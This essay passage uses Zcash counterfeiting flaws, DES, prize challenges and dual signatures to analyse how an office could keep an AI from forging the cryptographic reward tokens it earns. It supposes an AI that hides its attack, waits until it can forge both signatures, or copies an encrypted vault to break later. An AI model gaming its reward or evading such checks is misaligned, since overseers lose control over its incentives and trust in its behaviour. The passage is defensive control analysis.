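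IBM designed DES to resist differential cryptanalysis, but kept its reasons secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, which also knew of the attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed this account in 1994. Designers of other ciphers had no warning, and Biham and Shamir used the attack to break FEAL, a cipher that Japanese researchers had published in 1987. The secrecy did not harm DES's users, but for about 16 years public researchers studied every other cipher without knowing about an attack that at least two organisations could have used.

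A case closer to counterfeiting involves Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much. On a public ledger, anyone can add up the balances and see whether there are too many coins. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) explains that hidden amounts can't be added up this way, so the currency depends on the rules for checking each payment. The payer supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the payment follows the rules without revealing anything else about it.

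On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, discovered how to make such a proof for a false statement. The Electric Coin Company (2019) later traced the flaw to the research paper behind the proofs. The paper's set-up procedure produced numbers that honest users didn't need. A cheat could use them to get around a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. Zcash's software left these numbers out, but they appeared in a public transcript of the ceremony that had set up the system. Anyone with the transcript could have created unlimited hidden coins.

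Only four people knew about the flaw for the next eight months. They removed the transcript, pretended somebody had deleted it by accident, and hid the repair in a larger upgrade that took effect on 28 October. In November the company warned two other affected projects without telling them the details, and it told the public on 5 February 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that some other projects still appeared vulnerable. The developers kept the flaw secret to protect users, and a forger who had found it first could have kept it secret just as easily.

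### What the Zcash developers could establish

The company believed that nobody had counterfeited coins. An attack might have left a specific trace in the ledger, and a search found none. The developers couldn't see payments inside the hidden pool, but they could see how many coins had entered and left it, and withdrawals had never exceeded deposits.

Neither check could rule out forgery. A careful forger might have left no trace, and forged withdrawals can go unnoticed among genuine ones. If people had put in 1,000 coins and taken out 300, a forger could have withdrawn 500 counterfeits and still left 200 in the pool. The loss would be discovered only when honest holders tried to withdraw more than 200 of the 700 coins they still owned.

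The company also argued that very few people had the skill to find the flaw, and that many experts had missed it. This argument depends on the forger's ability, so it gives little assurance against a forger more capable than those experts.

Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, made much the same argument about a second flaw, in a newer pool called Orchard. Hornby, a security researcher, had found it on 29 May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, a day after Anthropic released the model. For four years, one of the rules for valid payments had been too loose and let false inputs through. In a private test, Hornby's exploit created unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins. Wilcox and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had exploited the flaw earlier, but they conceded that cryptography alone couldn't show whether anyone had.

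Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, wrote that nobody could know whether anyone had used the flaw to steal money. A reader objected that a planned upgrade would let anyone prove that nobody had. Zcash's founder, Zooko Wilcox, was more careful and distinguished the claim that nobody had ever made counterfeit coins from the claim that the current supply was sound, giving priority to the second (Bitcoinist, *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*).

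The upgrade took effect in July and closed Orchard to deposits and internal payments. According to Galaxy Research, Orchard held about 3.66 million coins at the time, worth roughly $1.7 billion. The upgrade relies on a rule called the turnstile, which stops more coins from leaving a pool than verifiably entered it. This keeps the total supply correct even if counterfeits exist, but the last holders to withdraw bear any shortfall.

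Galaxy Research also says that Orchard emptying without any excess would prove that nobody had used the flaw. But ZODL, one of Zcash's developers, says in its help page *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* that it expects Orchard never to empty completely, because some owners have lost their keys. Counterfeits could leave in place of those lost coins without creating an excess.

### Counting tokens and letting them expire

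The office can do better than Zcash because it doesn't need to hide who earned what. If each token has a serial number and the AI must hand in the token, the office can check the number against a log of every token it has issued. If the AI presents a valid signature on "Token 4,900, for copy 12" when the log stops at 4,817, the office knows that somebody has forged a signature or misused the key. The AI must not be able to change the log, and the office must check it before giving the reward. A list of spent tokens isn't enough, because a newly forged serial number wouldn't be on it.

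If tokens are anonymous, the office can only compare the number issued with the number redeemed. If it has issued 1,000 and the AI has redeemed 900 genuine ones, up to 100 forgeries can pass before redemptions exceed the number issued. Counting doesn't help with Bostrom's AI, because it never hands in its keys.

Expiry dates make the totals more informative. The office could sign each month's tokens with a separate key and refuse them after a deadline. The AI could exchange any it wanted to keep for new ones, and the office would count each exchange, much as the turnstile counts coins leaving Orchard. If the AI exchanged or redeemed every genuine token, adding even one forgery would cause an excess.

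Expiry also limits how long an attack can take. A forger who needs six months to work out a signing key gains nothing if the office stops accepting that key after two months. Expiry doesn't help against an attack that takes an hour, and it gives the AI another reason to distrust the office, which could refuse an exchange and let the AI's savings lapse. An AI that valued old tokens for their own sake wouldn't care about the deadline unless its designers had built the deadline into its goal.

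An issuer can retire a scheme before anyone breaks it. CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026) describes a proposal to stop new deposits into an older Zcash pool, which held about 400,000 coins, while still letting owners withdraw. Its supporters knew of no working attack but worried that advances in mathematics might let someone forge the pool's proofs.

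### Prizes for breaking weaker versions

An office can also pay outsiders to attack weakened copies of its scheme. In 1991 the company RSA began publishing numbers to factor, with cash prizes for many of them. Researchers factored a 512-bit number in 1999 and a 768-bit number in 2009, so people who used 1,024-bit keys had warning that their keys were becoming less safe.

The reward office could publish hashes of secrets that are 60, 80, 100 and 120 bits long, and offer a prize for recovering each one. If somebody recovered the 120-bit secret, the office would know that the hash function had a shortcut or that the secret had leaked, because nobody could make 2¹²⁰ guesses. It could also offer prizes for reversing versions of the hash function with some steps removed.

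Offering a prize for breaking a smaller version of a scheme works best when attacks improve gradually. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of the cryptographic scheme SIKE, but the 2022 attack broke that version in minutes and the full-size one in about an hour, so the prize gave no useful warning. *Mathematics* (2026), a blog post by the security company Keyfactor, describes the opposite problem, in which each small improvement in attacks leaves the scheme working and attracts little attention, although the losses in security add up over several years.

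Someone also has to claim the prize for it to reveal a failure. An AI that values tokens more than money would keep its attack secret, so the office needs entrants who don't care about the tokens, including researchers using other AI systems. The prizes would have to be large enough to attract attempts as costly as the $100,000 one on HAWK.

### Requiring two signatures

After a claimed attack on lattice-based cryptography turned out to contain a mistake, Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, recommended combining algorithms so that the combination is as secure as the strongest one. The office could sign each token with both a lattice scheme and a hash-based scheme, using separate keys. If the verifier requires both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes.

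Suppose the office thinks that, over the life of the tokens, the lattice scheme has a 10% chance of failing and the hash-based scheme a 5% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

But the failures may have a common cause, because one very capable AI could attack both schemes. Suppose that a system able to break the hash-based scheme would also break the lattice scheme nine times out of ten. The chance that both fail is then

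0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

Each scheme is as likely to fail as before, but the combination is nine times as likely to fail as first calculated, which makes it barely safer than the hash-based scheme alone. The second signature still helps against a discovery that affects only one family, such as a better attack on lattices.

The verifier must require both signatures to be valid. If it accepted either one alone, a forger would need to break only one scheme, and the chance of at least one failing is 14.5% if failures are independent. Software that lets users change algorithms sometimes creates this weakness by accident, and Keyfactor warns that attackers can make such software use an older or weaker option.

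Using two signature schemes can also reveal when one of them has been broken. A token with a valid lattice signature and an invalid hash-based one suggests that somebody can forge lattice signatures. But a careful AI would not submit such a token, because it can check both signatures itself and wait until it can forge both.

### Preparing a replacement

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which MeriTalk describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, published its recommendations on 30 November 2026 after assessing Anthropic's lattice results. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would leave them relying on older systems that a quantum computer could break more easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes its advice to choose the "highest security level each application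 can support", to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to design systems so that people can replace a scheme quickly. Free Press Journal adds that the group wants NIST to standardise more varied public-key systems, even if this means some loss of efficiency.

Large organisations need years to make such changes. MeriTalk reports that US agencies have until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. A single office with one verifier could switch in a day if it had already installed a second scheme and stored the new public key in the verifier. If the office waited until the old scheme was broken and then used it to sign the announcement of the new key, the AI could forge an announcement that named a key of its own.

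Zcash's experience suggests rehearsing the switch. Repairs took almost eight months in 2018 and about five days in 2026. Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026) reports that the developers froze the pool first because a direct repair might have shown attackers where the flaw was. Their first attempt to freeze it failed because of coordination problems.

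A late break does more damage to encryption than to signatures. Anyone who has stored encrypted messages can read them once the cipher fails, and Keyfactor points out that changing the cipher afterwards can't make them secret again. If a signature scheme fails, the tokens the office has already issued are still genuine, and the office can sign them again with a new scheme. The office needs its log to identify those tokens, because the AI could backdate a forgery.

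This remedy works only if the office learns of the break in time. The office can cancel forged tokens that the AI hasn't used, but it can't take back a reward that the AI has already enjoyed. Reissuing tokens would also do little to restore the incentive of Bostrom's AI, which cares mostly about the first token. His scheme is also exposed to the problem with encryption, because an AI that copied an encrypted backup of the vault today could read every unissued number in it if the cipher failed ten years later.

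### When weaker checks help

Checks that depend on the counterfeiter's ability are useful as a backup to a cryptographic check if they look for different evidence. The office could monitor how much computing power the AI uses, since a long search for a key would raise the electricity bill. It could also have an employee compare each token with the work it was supposedly issued for. Neither check weakens the cryptographic protection as long as every token must still pass the signature test.

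People may wrongly treat a clean record as proof that nothing has happened. Suppose the office thinks there is a 10% chance that a clumsy forger is at work, a 10% chance that a superhuman one is, and an 80% chance that there is no forger. Over a year, its checks would have a 90% chance of catching the clumsy forger and a 1% chance of catching the superhuman one. If the year passes without an alarm, the chance of a clumsy forger falls to about 1.1%, but the chance of a superhuman one rises slightly, to about 10.9%.
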